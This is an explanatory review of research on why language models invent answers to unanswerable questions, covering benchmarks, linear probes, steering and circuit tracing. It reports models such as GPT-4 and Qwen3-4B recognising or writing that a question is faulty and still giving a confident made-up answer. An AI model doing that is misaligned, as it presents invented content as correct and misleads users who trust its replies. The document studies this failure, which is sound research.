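# Do language models that recognise unanswerable questions still make up answers? Where the failure arises

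## From question to answer: the stages and how each is tested

A large language model generates text by continuing it. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This produces a reply whether or not the question has an answer. A question is unanswerable if no correct answer exists or if the available information does not determine one. An invented answer to such a question, presented as correct, is a hallucination. The model can instead abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any reply that withholds a direct answer as abstention, whether it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question.

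The same model can recognise that a question is unanswerable and still make up an answer to it. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question describes a classifier tested on balanced data, meaning equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The question gives an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% (the share of the classifier's positive calls that were right) and a recall of 85% (the share of positive cases it caught). It asks for the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). OpenAI's GPT-4 applied the formula and answered 0.874. When asked instead whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 replied that the three figures cannot all hold on balanced data.

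That objection is correct. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, a recall of 85% means 15 missed positives, so even a classifier with no errors on the negatives gets only 185 of 200 right, or 92.5%. The answer of 0.874 still stands if the accuracy is the misprint, because the F1 formula doesn't use accuracy. But the question doesn't show which figure is wrong, and GPT-4 didn't indicate in its first reply that any of them was.

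GPT-4's first reply may have gone wrong because nothing in its processing detected the clash until the model was prompted to look for it, or because something did detect the clash but the model answered anyway. GPT-4 may also tend to find fault with any question when asked for faults. Two replies to one question are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Five stages

We can divide the path from question to reply into five stages: understanding the question, retrieving the relevant facts, recognising whether the question has an answer, choosing to answer or abstain, and composing the reply. This division is useful for sorting failures because failures at different stages leave different traces. Nobody has found five modules matching these stages inside a language model, and one computation may well serve several stages.

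In the F1 question, a model that misunderstands might pass over the word "balanced", without which the figures are consistent (they fit a data set in which about one case in five is positive). A model short of facts might not know the relation between recall and accuracy that exposes the clash. Recognition fails if the model understands the word and knows the relation, and gets each right when asked about it alone, but neither its replies nor its internal states distinguish the faulty question from a sound one. Choice fails if the model registers the clash but computes the score anyway. Composition fails if the model makes a good choice but the text departs from it, as when the model begins to object and then names the wrong figure.

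Some of these failures have been observed separately in experiments. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose the correct one of two candidates, and separately tested them, without documents, on the two facts that determine the choice. For one Claude configuration, about 61% of the wrong choices were on items where it had answered both factual questions correctly. Those items had correct answers, so the finding isn't specific to unanswerable questions, but it shows that a model can answer wrongly even when it can recall the relevant facts.

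*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives an example of the choosing stage. A question asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but it omits the opening rate. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, routinely note the gap in those steps, then assume a rate and report an exact price. After writing that a premise was missing, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still answered in this way more than 40% of the time.

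*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence that the model chooses between answering and abstaining before the first word of its reply. It took the score the model gives to its likeliest opening token for any other reply and subtracted the score of its likeliest opening token for an abstention. Across ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of this margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases on average. About 5% of the components in the median model carried most of the weight in the analysis. This is some evidence that choosing is a real event inside the model. However, the components that push towards answering act in earlier layers than those that push towards abstention, which are often too weak to reverse the result. This suggests that choosing begins before recognition has finished, and not after it as in the scheme.

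Choosing and composing are even harder to separate. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) isolates cases in which a model gave substantial probability to the right answer at the decisive token but emitted something else. Although this looks like a failure of composition, the decisive token in a short answer is the first one, where choosing and composing happen in the same step.

### Five kinds of unanswerable question

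Questions lack answers for different reasons, and the reason affects which stage is likely to give way.

Some unanswerable questions are formally impossible because a rule of mathematics or of a programming language excludes any answer. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) uses the example of cot(−540°), which is undefined because the cotangent divides by the sine, and the sine of −540° is zero. It also uses the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which raises an error because `startswith` checks how a piece of text begins, and 1 is a number. Models sometimes answer 0 to the first and True to the second.

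Other questions have an answer, but the supplied passage does not contain it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) gives the example of a text on English architecture in which the Norman period follows the Anglo-Saxon and precedes the Early Gothic. The question is what came after Early Gothic. An architectural historian could answer it, but the task is to answer from the passage, which does not include that information.

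A false-premise question assumes something untrue. One question that Ahn and colleagues collected states that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks how enthalpy (roughly, heat content) matters in metallurgy. Quenching cools hot metal quickly to harden it, while tempering reheats it to make it less brittle. The rest of the question is sound, so it is easy to answer that part without correcting the error.

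Ambiguous and underspecified questions could be answered if the user supplied more information. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight. An ambiguous question such as "Who won the final?" doesn't specify which final.

The last kind of question is about something unknown or invented. Nobody recorded what Socrates ate on his tenth birthday, and Velmoria has no capital because the country is made up. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) built a test set along these lines, with ordinary factual questions about both invented and real countries.

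The boundaries between these kinds of question are not sharp. The F1 question is formally impossible as written, but correcting one figure would make it an ordinary exercise. The list also omits kinds that Kirichenko and colleagues include, such as matters of opinion and questions whose answers changed after the model's training. The distinctions still matter because a model needs something different to recognise each kind. It must apply a rule to spot an impossible expression, read carefully to see that a passage lacks the answer, and know a fact about the world to catch a false premise. To recognise an invented country, it must detect that it has no memory of the place, which may be hard to tell from having a memory of an obscure one. Du and Hu therefore warn against pooling such questions into one category, and a result for one kind is weak evidence about another.

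### Tests that look at replies

In a multiple-choice test the model picks from fixed options, one of which may be "I abstain" or "none of the above", so scoring is easy. But a model may tend to choose or avoid the abstaining option whatever the question, so the test needs a control in which the correct option is listed. Without it, a model that abstains often would seem good at recognising when the correct answer is missing. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models the same science questions twice, once with the correct option listed and once with it replaced by another wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% depending on the model. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average.

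A direct request to judge asks the model, without offering options, whether the question has a fault that prevents a valid answer. GPT-4 passed this test on the F1 question. The test measures recognition in the model's replies, but it has the same weakness as multiple choice, and more strongly, because the request itself suggests that something may be wrong.

Suppose a model judges 100 faulty questions and 100 sound ones. It flags 95 of the faulty ones, a recall of 95%, which would look near-perfect on a benchmark made up only of faulty questions. But it also flags 60 of the sound ones, a false alarm rate of 60%, so it gets only 40% of them right. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, is (95 + 40)/2 = 67.5%. Flagging every question or guessing at random would score 50%. The model's flags are less reliable in ordinary use, because most questions are sound. If one question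 in twenty is faulty, then out of 1,000 questions the model flags about 48 of the 50 faulty ones and 570 of the 950 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in twelve is right.

These invented figures are realistic. When Wagner told models to point out any false assumption they found, the open model Llama-3.1-8B contested 74% of the questions with false premises and 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B contested 76% and 78% respectively, a balanced accuracy of 49%.

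Free-form answering comes closest to everyday use. The model gets the question, with no answer options and no request to judge whether it can be answered, and writes its own reply. At scale, another language model usually decides whether that reply counts as an abstention. The grader that Kirichenko and colleagues used was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

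A free-form test should also have no required fields. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed GPT-5.5 a social-media post with a count of its replies but none of their text, and asked how people were reacting. When answering in prose, the model declined to characterise the reaction 98% of the time. When it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment, it invented a sentiment in all 40 trials. The post and question were the same in both formats, so a difference in facts cannot explain the change, and a model's record in one format is a poor guide to its record in another.

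Running both tests on the same questions measures the gap between judging and answering. Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 faulty questions when asked to judge them, but abstains on 35 of the same 100 in free form. These totals show only that it answered between 55 and 65 of the questions it flagged. The number is 55 if all 35 abstentions were on flagged questions, and 65 if 10 of them were on the questions it had failed to flag.

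| Out of 100 faulty questions | Greatest overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then abstained | 35 | 25 |
| Flagged, then answered | 55 | 65 |
| Not flagged, but abstained | 0 | 10 |
| Not flagged, and answered | 10 | 0 |

So the model flagged at least 55 questions in one setting but answered them in the other. Whether it recognised the fault in all of them depends on its false alarm rate. If it also flags 60 of 100 sound questions, many of the 90 flags may have nothing to do with the fault, and the gap becomes much smaller.

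### Tests that look inside

Replies show only the end of the process, so researchers study earlier stages by reading the model's hidden states. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each of the 32 layers computes 4,096 numbers per token. No single number has an obvious meaning, but the whole list can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, where questions that the model processes alike tend to be near one another. The hidden state at the last token before the reply is especially useful because the model has by then processed the entire question but written nothing.

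A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal state. It multiplies each number in that state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Without changing the model, researchers fit the probe's weights on questions they have already labelled as answerable or unanswerable, then test the probe on new ones.

An even simpler method needs no fitting. Average the hidden states of the unanswerable questions, average those of the answerable ones, and subtract:

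v = mean(unanswerable) − mean(answerable)

The result is a direction in the space of states along which the two groups differ. If each state had only two numbers, the average might be (4, 2) for unanswerable questions and (1, 2) for answerable ones. The direction would be the difference, (3, 0), so only the first number would matter. A new question with the state (3.5, 5) would count as unanswerable, because 3.5 is above the midpoint of 2.5. Lavi and colleagues do the same in thousands of dimensions. They compute one candidate direction for each layer and token position, keep the one that is most effective at making the model abstain, and score each new question by how far its state lies along that direction.

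The usual measure of such a score's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. If three unanswerable questions score 9, 7 and 4, and three answerable ones score 6, 3 and 1, then eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC equals balanced accuracy if ties count as half, so the over-eager model above would get 0.675.

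AUROC does not depend on where the threshold between yes and no is set, so a model can rank questions well even if its threshold is badly placed. The margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured had an average AUROC of 0.81, yet it favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

A probe can also reach a high AUROC without detecting whether questions are answerable. If the unanswerable questions in a benchmark are mostly about philosophy and the answerable ones mostly about geography, the probe may only be detecting the topic. The remedy is to compare it with a surface baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of the question and nothing of the model. On SelfAware, a benchmark whose two classes come from different sources, Wagner found probe scores of 0.97 to 0.99, but a simple word-based classifier reached 0.87. On CREPE, where both the sound questions and those with false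 premises come from the same internet forum, the word-based classifier fell to 0.59 and the probes to between 0.69 and 0.73. The CREPE probe scores are more informative, though lower, because the wording of a question is a weaker clue to its class there.

Even a probe that beats its baseline shows only that the information is present in the model's states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limits of the method. The most important one for hallucination is that a property can be readable from a model's states without affecting its output. Steering tests whether it has an effect. During generation, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state, h + αv, or subtract it, and observe the replies. If adding it makes the model object to sound questions, and subtracting it makes the model answer faulty questions it had objected to, the direction has some effect on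 behaviour.

Pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction can garble its output, which may be mistaken for a change in its decision whether to answer. Du and Hu therefore repeat each push with a random direction of the same size and attribute only the difference in effect to the answerability direction. Even with this control, steering shows only that amplifying a signal can change the reply, not that the model relies on that signal when it isn't being steered.

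### Encoding failures and routing failures

The two main explanations of the F1 case are an encoding failure and a routing failure, terms that come from Du and Hu. In an encoding failure, the model does not represent that the question is unanswerable. In a routing failure, it does, but the representation does not control the reply. Here, "represent" means only that the hidden state contains a signal that a simple reader can detect before the first word of the reply. It does not imply that the model believes anything or is holding something back.

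An encoding failure occurs at the recognition stage or earlier, because a model that lacks the relevant fact cannot recognise the fault in the question. A routing failure occurs between recognition and choice. If, on questions that the model still answers, a probe beats a baseline that uses only the question's wording, routing is the better explanation. The case for routing is stronger if steering along the same direction changes the replies. If the probe does no better than the baseline, an encoding failure is more likely, though a linear probe can miss a signal that the model stores in a more complicated form.

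A gap between judging and answering can come from an encoding failure as well as a routing failure. A request to look for faults is part of the text that the model processes, and it can trigger a check that a plain request for an answer does not. GPT-4 may have represented the clash between the three figures only in the conversation where someone asked about it, in which case its 0.874 reflects an encoding failure. Telling the two failures apart requires hidden states recorded under the plain prompt, and not every probing study uses one. Lavi and colleagues, for instance, recorded theirs under a prompt that already invited the model to abstain.

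## Multiple-choice tests of whether a question can be answered

Suppose a model hears a recording of a barking dog, is asked what colour the dog is, and replies "brown". A researcher could look for the source of the error by testing the same item in three forms. One multiple-choice question would check whether the model knows it has to name a colour rather than, say, a breed. Another would check whether it recognises that the colour can't be determined from the recording. In the third form, the model would get the question alone and write its own reply. A model that passed both checks and still replied "brown" would have understood the question and, at least when prompted, recognised that the recording couldn't answer it.

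No published study seems to have asked models the same unanswerable questions in all three forms. The evidence on understanding and recognition comes from separate studies, with different questions and mostly different models, so nobody can use it to trace one invented answer back through the stages.

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, 2025) tested models on 20,068 problems and found that even the best models of the time often satisfied only part of a query that set several conditions. They either left a condition out or responded to something the query never mentioned. Leaving out a condition could turn an unanswerable question into an ordinary one. If a model skips the word "balanced" in the F1 question, for example, nothing in the rest of the question makes it unanswerable. But Hao measured missed conditions in general and did not estimate how many invented answers start with one.

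The nearest thing to a staged test of recognition uses sound. The question about the dog's colour comes from Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, a multiple-choice benchmark for models that take audio as well as text. Kuan and Lee start from ordinary questions, such as which animal is making a noise, and alter them in one of three ways:

- They remove the correct option, so that a model hearing a dog has to choose between cat, bird, lion, frog and "None of the above".
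- They replace the options with things of the wrong kind, such as moods for a question about an instrument.
- They replace the question with one that the recording cannot answer.

An altered item counts only if the model got the original right. This excludes most cases in which the model can't identify the sound, though an item still counts if the model guessed the original correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio named the right musical instrument in 58.6% of the original items. On the altered versions, it rejected the options 7.6% of the time when the correct one was missing and 87.2% of the time when they were of the wrong kind. When the question could not be answered from the recording, the model indicated this 90.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar but milder pattern, with rates of 37.5%, 77.1% and 70.8% for the same three alterations.

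Only the last alteration makes the question itself unanswerable. "What animal is this?" still has an answer when "dog" is missing from the list, and a model writing its own reply could give it. A model that chooses "cat" has failed to reject a bad list. Many multiple-choice tests of "unanswerable" questions measure this failure rather than whether a model can tell that a question has no answer.

### MetaMedQA and its 2026 rerun

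*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Each question has four substantive options, plus separate options for "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". A substantive option is correct for 1,096 questions, "None of the above" for 115, and "I don't know or cannot answer" for the remaining 162. Of those 162, 100 are about an organ that does not exist. The rest are malformed, and some refer to images or other media that the test does not supply.

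In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave the exam to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI. Jev only assigns probabilities to the options the user supplies and writes no text. In the prompt, the researchers asked which option was correct but did not warn that some questions might have no answer. With reasoning on at its default setting, GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable questions right. It chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions where that was correct, but it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 14 of the 162 questions (8.6%) where that was correct.

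GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 46.1% and 3.7% on the same two groups in the original study. The prompts and decoding differed, so the comparison is rough, but the newer model is much better at detecting that the right option is missing and hardly better at choosing "I don't know". *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis of the exam with two other OpenAI models, likewise argues that a model may have one of these abilities without the other.

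Part of the low score may come from the wording of the option. "I don't know or cannot answer" combines a statement about the model with a statement about the question. A model that has settled on an answer, even a wrong one, would be reporting falsely if it said it didn't know. GPT-6 Sol chose the option only 16 times in the whole exam and was right 14 of those times, so it seems to treat the option as a last resort. For a question about an imaginary organ, "None of the above" is a defensible choice, since nothing on the list is true of an organ that does not exist, but the scoring counts it as wrong.

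The breakdown for the 100 fictional-organ questions therefore matters more than the headline score. The split that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho discuss in their text, 52 substantive answers against 38 and 10 for the other two options, belongs to Jev. GPT-6 Sol's figures are different:

| Choices on 100 fictional-organ questions | Substantive option | "None of the above" | "I don't know or cannot answer" |
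|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 52 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 63 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning | 40 | 56 | 4 |

If we count either form of rejection, GPT-6 Sol rejected the substantive options 37 times with reasoning and 60 times without it. So reasoning made the model more likely to give a substantive answer about an organ that doesn't exist, even though it slightly improved its overall exam score. This may be because reasoning gives the model room to build a case for one of the options. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each condition only once, but a change of 23 questions in 100 is large enough to take seriously.

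Results were worse on the malformed questions. Subtracting the fictional-organ questions from the totals leaves 62 of these, and GPT-6 Sol with reasoning chose a substantive option for 55 of them. Some of these choices may be reasonable, because a good doctor can often guess the diagnosis when a question describes the patient in detail but mentions a missing X-ray. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho used the published answers without having clinicians check them again, so it is unclear how many of the 62 are impossible to answer.

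In the original study, GPT-4o chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for 3.7% of the questions where that was correct (6 questions). When Griot and colleagues warned it that some questions might be unanswerable, this rose to between 44.4% and 51.8% (72 to 84 questions), depending on the prompt. The result without a warning was therefore a poor measure of what GPT-4o could detect. How much of the gain is better recognition depends on the false alarm rate under the same warnings.

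Kuan and Lee saw the same effect in audio. Every model did better when instructed to choose the abstaining option where it applied, and Kuan and Lee concluded that the models had a latent ability to identify unanswerable questions. The same caution applies to that conclusion.

### Tests in which every option is wrong

Some researchers remove the option to abstain. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with two wrong options and told them to reply only with A or B. One question is 0 + 0, with the options 1 and 4. A model passes if it says that neither option is right or if it gives the unlisted correct answer.

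They ran the test in three versions. One prompt mentioned that the answer might not be among the options, another gave no hint, and a third told the model to choose one of the two even if both were wrong. As a control, they also gave each model questions with one correct option. These are some of the results on simple addition, for models that were current in 2024:

| Model | Control: one option correct | Both wrong, with hint | Both wrong, no hint | Both wrong, told to choose |
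|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base model | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after preference training | 89.1% | 53% | 16% | 16% |

Given the control column, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could add, and it rejected the bad options almost every time with a one-sentence hint in the prompt, but almost never without it. As with GPT-4 and the F1 question, the model may have detected the problem all along or checked for it only when prompted.

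Low scores are hard to interpret here because a model told to reply only with A or B, and then to choose even if both are wrong, is following instructions when it chooses. If it objects anyway, that is good evidence that it noticed something, but choosing without objecting is weak evidence that it didn't.

A high score may not mean that a model compared its answer with the options. A base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training to follow instructions, can pass by ignoring the instruction to reply with a letter and writing "0". This could explain some of the base model's advantage over its preference-trained version. Góral and colleagues instead see the advantage as a sign that training models to be helpful can make them less likely to question a flawed request. Their results are mixed on this point, since preference training raised the score of another mathematical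 model, DeepSeekMath-7B, to 100% in all three versions.

The exact wording also matters a good deal. In the version without a hint, Llama 3.1-405B scored 42.5% with the original instruction to reply only with A or B, but averaged 80.2% across six ways of phrasing that instruction. Oddly, the table also shows that Llama did better when ordered to choose than when given no extra instruction.

Góral and colleagues also replaced the wrong numbers with random nouns, so that a sum might have "chair" and "apple" as its options. Llama 3.1-405B and the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B rejected these options every time. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku consistently chose one of the nouns, probably because they were following the instruction rather than because they failed to recognise that a chair is not a number.

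Studies disagree about whether options of the wrong kind are easier to reject. For most audio models, they were easier to reject than a list that merely lacked the right answer. *Beyond Perception* (2025) reports the opposite in a small test of GPT-4o on 60 visual items. The model made up answers more often when the options for a question about the number of objects were positions than when they were wrong numbers. This evidence is limited, but the conflict is a reason not to assume that mismatched options make the test easier for every model.

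People make this mistake too, though less often than most of these models. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. On average, the volunteers answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly and caught 2.02 of the three trick questions, though 14 caught none. They also write that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions, but their own figures contradict this. If 14 people caught none and the average was 2.02, at least 29 of the 50 must have caught all three.

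### Invented concepts, in multiple choice and yes-or-no form

In the tests above, the model often has a correct answer available, but a question about an invented concept has none. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about invented concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion. For each question, the model marked one of its four options as correct. The other models, and the same model in a new conversation, then tried to answer.

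Because the questions had no facts behind them, the answers should have matched the marked option about 25% of the time, but they matched 54% of the time. In another version, the question-writing model first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about its invented concept and then based a question on that paragraph. The match rate rose to 86%, even though the answering model saw only the question. Some models had often refused to answer the first kind of question, but refusals almost disappeared in this version.

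Part of the explanation is that the models that wrote the questions left clues to the answers. In the paragraph-based questions, the marked option was the longest more than half the time for most of these models. Zhou and colleagues answered 340 of the questions themselves, using any clues they could find, and did worse than the models being tested. Choosing the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as a free-standing reply did no better than these human guesses. The tested models seem to have picked up other patterns in how other models write questions and wrong answers.

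With the fictional organ, too, a model that picks a substantive answer may be using the same clues that help it on real exams rather than guessing at random. Those clues would make questions about an imaginary subject seem as answerable as real ones. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) built a separate benchmark about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, because they suspected that medical multiple-choice scores reward pattern recognition and test-taking tricks.

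Zhou and colleagues then checked whether the models could tell that the concepts were invented. They added a fifth option, "This question cannot be answered since the concept does not exist", and counted how often models chose it. They also showed the models the textbook-style paragraphs and asked whether each described a real concept. On average, models said that the paragraphs did not describe real concepts much more often than they chose the fifth option on the questions based on those paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models can identify some fictional content when asked directly but often fail to use this knowledge when answering questions.

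The comparison is suggestive, but the two tests differ in the text shown as well as the question asked. The yes-or-no question was about a whole paragraph, which contains much more material for spotting an invention than a single exam question. The detection rate also comes only from invented paragraphs, so there is no false alarm rate to compare it with. A cleaner test would pair the exam question itself with "Is this concept real?" and include questions about obscure but real concepts. The models are also old, and their individual scores are weak evidence about current ones.

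*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, gives a theoretical reason to expect some gap of this kind. It argues that producing a valid output is in a sense harder than judging whether a given output is valid, because producing one implicitly involves that judgement. Multiple choice falls somewhere in between. The model doesn't have to compose an answer, but it has to compare several candidates, and to recognise an unanswerable question it has to prefer "no answer exists" to the most plausible of the others.

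### How the options affect the result

Answer options give a model information that it would not have in an ordinary conversation. An option stating that the concept does not exist raises that possibility, and in an exam-like setting it may even suggest that this is the correct answer to some questions. Multiple choice can therefore make a model look better at recognising unanswerable questions than it would be in free-form answering.

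The list of options can also make a model more likely to pick an answer to an unanswerable question, because four specific, well-written medical options imply that somebody thought the question made sense. In the 2026 rerun of MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol could return only one of the six listed letters, so it could not explain that the organ was unfamiliar or that an image was missing. Usman found that a model that declines to answer in prose can invent an answer when a form field requires one, and a fixed list of letters may have a similar effect even when one letter stands for "I don't know".

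Explaining what an abstaining option means does not always help. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested GPT-6 Sol on PubMedQA, which asks research questions about medical abstracts with the conclusions removed. The options were yes, no and maybe, and the prompt explained that "maybe" was for inconclusive or mixed evidence. With reasoning, the model chose "maybe" for only 14 of the 55 abstracts where that was the expert's answer. Some of these labels are disputable, since a single human annotator agreed with the official answers on only 78% of the whole set.

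A model can also score well on multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options. On DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published medical cases, OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 diagnosed 31.1% correctly in free form and 61.9% when given four options. If it had known the answer to 31.1% and guessed blindly on the rest, it would have scored about 48%. The remaining 14 points or so suggest that it could sometimes rule out wrong diagnoses, or recognise the right one, when it could not produce the diagnosis itself.

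The same process can produce a correct "None of the above". A model that rejects each of four options as slightly wrong will choose it without checking whether the question has an answer. A good model probably does this with a sum whose correct answer is missing, since it works out the total and doesn't find it among the options. Asked about an imaginary organ, a model might reject all four options because none sounds familiar, and it would choose the same letter as a model that had identified the organ as fictional.

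The order of the options also affects the results. The match rate generally rose when Zhou and colleagues kept the options in the order the question-writing model had produced them instead of shuffling them. The rise was as much as 10% when models answered their own questions of the first kind, and models also refused those questions more often. Góral and colleagues averaged over the original order and a shuffled one to account for this. In the MetaMedQA rerun, "I don't know or cannot answer" was always the last option, so a tendency to avoid the last letter would have lowered the score for every unanswerable question. One run with a fixed order can't show whether a model avoided the option because of its position or its meaning.

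It can also be hard to tell which option a model chose. Moroni, Gioffré and colleagues (2025) point out that multiple-choice scores depend on several factors besides the model's knowledge, especially when the model writes freely before it selects. Kuan and Lee had to use pattern-matching rules to extract choices from free text because most audio models don't naturally reply with a letter. Under such rules, a reply that explains why no option fits but never uses the expected words could count as a failure.

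### When a multiple-choice score counts as recognition

A multiple-choice score is evidence of recognition in a model's replies if the model chooses an abstaining option much more often for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones with the same list of options. We can check this for MetaMedQA from the published counts. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol chose one of the two abstaining options for 2.3% of the answerable questions and 27% of the 162 unanswerable ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 62%. Without reasoning, the rates were 3.0% and 43%, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. GPT-6 Sol therefore distinguishes the two groups to some extent, which isn't apparent from the headline figure of 8.6%. Its score of 73.9% on questions with a missing option isn't evidence of this, because those questions have answers.

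The 27% still needs a better control. The names of invented organs do not appear in the medical texts a model was trained on, whereas most of the answerable questions are about familiar anatomy, so a model could separate the two by detecting unfamiliar words. Questions about rare but real structures would test this, since a model that only avoids unfamiliar names would reject those as unanswerable too.

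A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.1% to 99% after a hint, and GPT-4o's rose from 3.7% to around half after a warning, so a model can detect far more than its score suggests. Neither result can distinguish an encoding failure from a routing failure, which would require examining hidden states. A good score does little to predict free-form answering, where the user provides no list of options and the prompt doesn't mention that the question might have no answer.

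## Whether the model has the facts: invented names and facts left unused

Some invented answers may arise before a model chooses whether to answer or abstain. If it processes a made-up athlete's name like a real one, it has no signal that a question about the athlete's birthplace is faulty. It may also have the fact that makes a question impossible but not use it, in which case the question will look ordinary. Researchers have studied the first problem mostly by looking inside models, and the second by asking models for the needed facts one at a time.

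### How a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unknown to the model, which apologises and replies that it can't find a record of such a person. To see why, Anthropic broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and mapped which of them drove the first word of the reply. The map suggests this sequence:

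1. The layout of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. It seems to do so whatever the user asks, so declining is the default.
2. The fragments of Batkin's name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. Features related to sport push towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" group outweighs them and the reply opens with an apology.
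4. If the name is Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate others that represent known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

The default seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Anthropic gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation layout, it continued with "pickleball". This is a sensible continuation, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport.

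Anthropic checked the map by intervening on the features. Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin conversation made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them in the Jordan conversation sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But boosting the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport, although, going by the map, it should have been. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, which Anthropic took as a sign that the map is incomplete.

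Because this mechanism responds to the name, it can fail when the model recognises the name but doesn't have the fact needed to answer. Anthropic asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the known-name features from the Jordan conversation were also active, though more weakly, and were inhibiting the "can't answer" group. When Anthropic suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. The familiar name therefore seems to have switched off the default, and the model then gave a plausible guess.

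A study of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, shows the same gap between names and facts, though it is only a single case. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) used the dispersion of the models' activations to separate famous athletes from obscure real ones. The separation was between 0.97 and 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet under strict marking of questions about the 42 famous athletes, the smallest model got none right and the largest got 19. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect signal that a name is familiar while having almost none of the facts.

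*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) offers a likely reason why models know names without knowing the dates that go with them. Web pages mention a famous bridge thousands of times, but few of those mentions include the year it opened. This gap widens as the subject becomes more prominent. If familiarity switches off the model's default of declining to answer, we should expect many invented answers about minor facts in the lives of famous people.

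Bielik's activation score separated obscure real athletes from invented ones much less well, at 0.70 to 0.82, and some of that separation may reflect how plausible the names look. Questions about obscure athletes still have answers, so a familiarity signal can be a reasonable guide to whether the model can answer but a poor guide to whether an answer exists. The fictional-organ questions in MetaMedQA raise the same problem.

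### Does the model use the familiarity signal?

Anthropic's work built on an earlier finding. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

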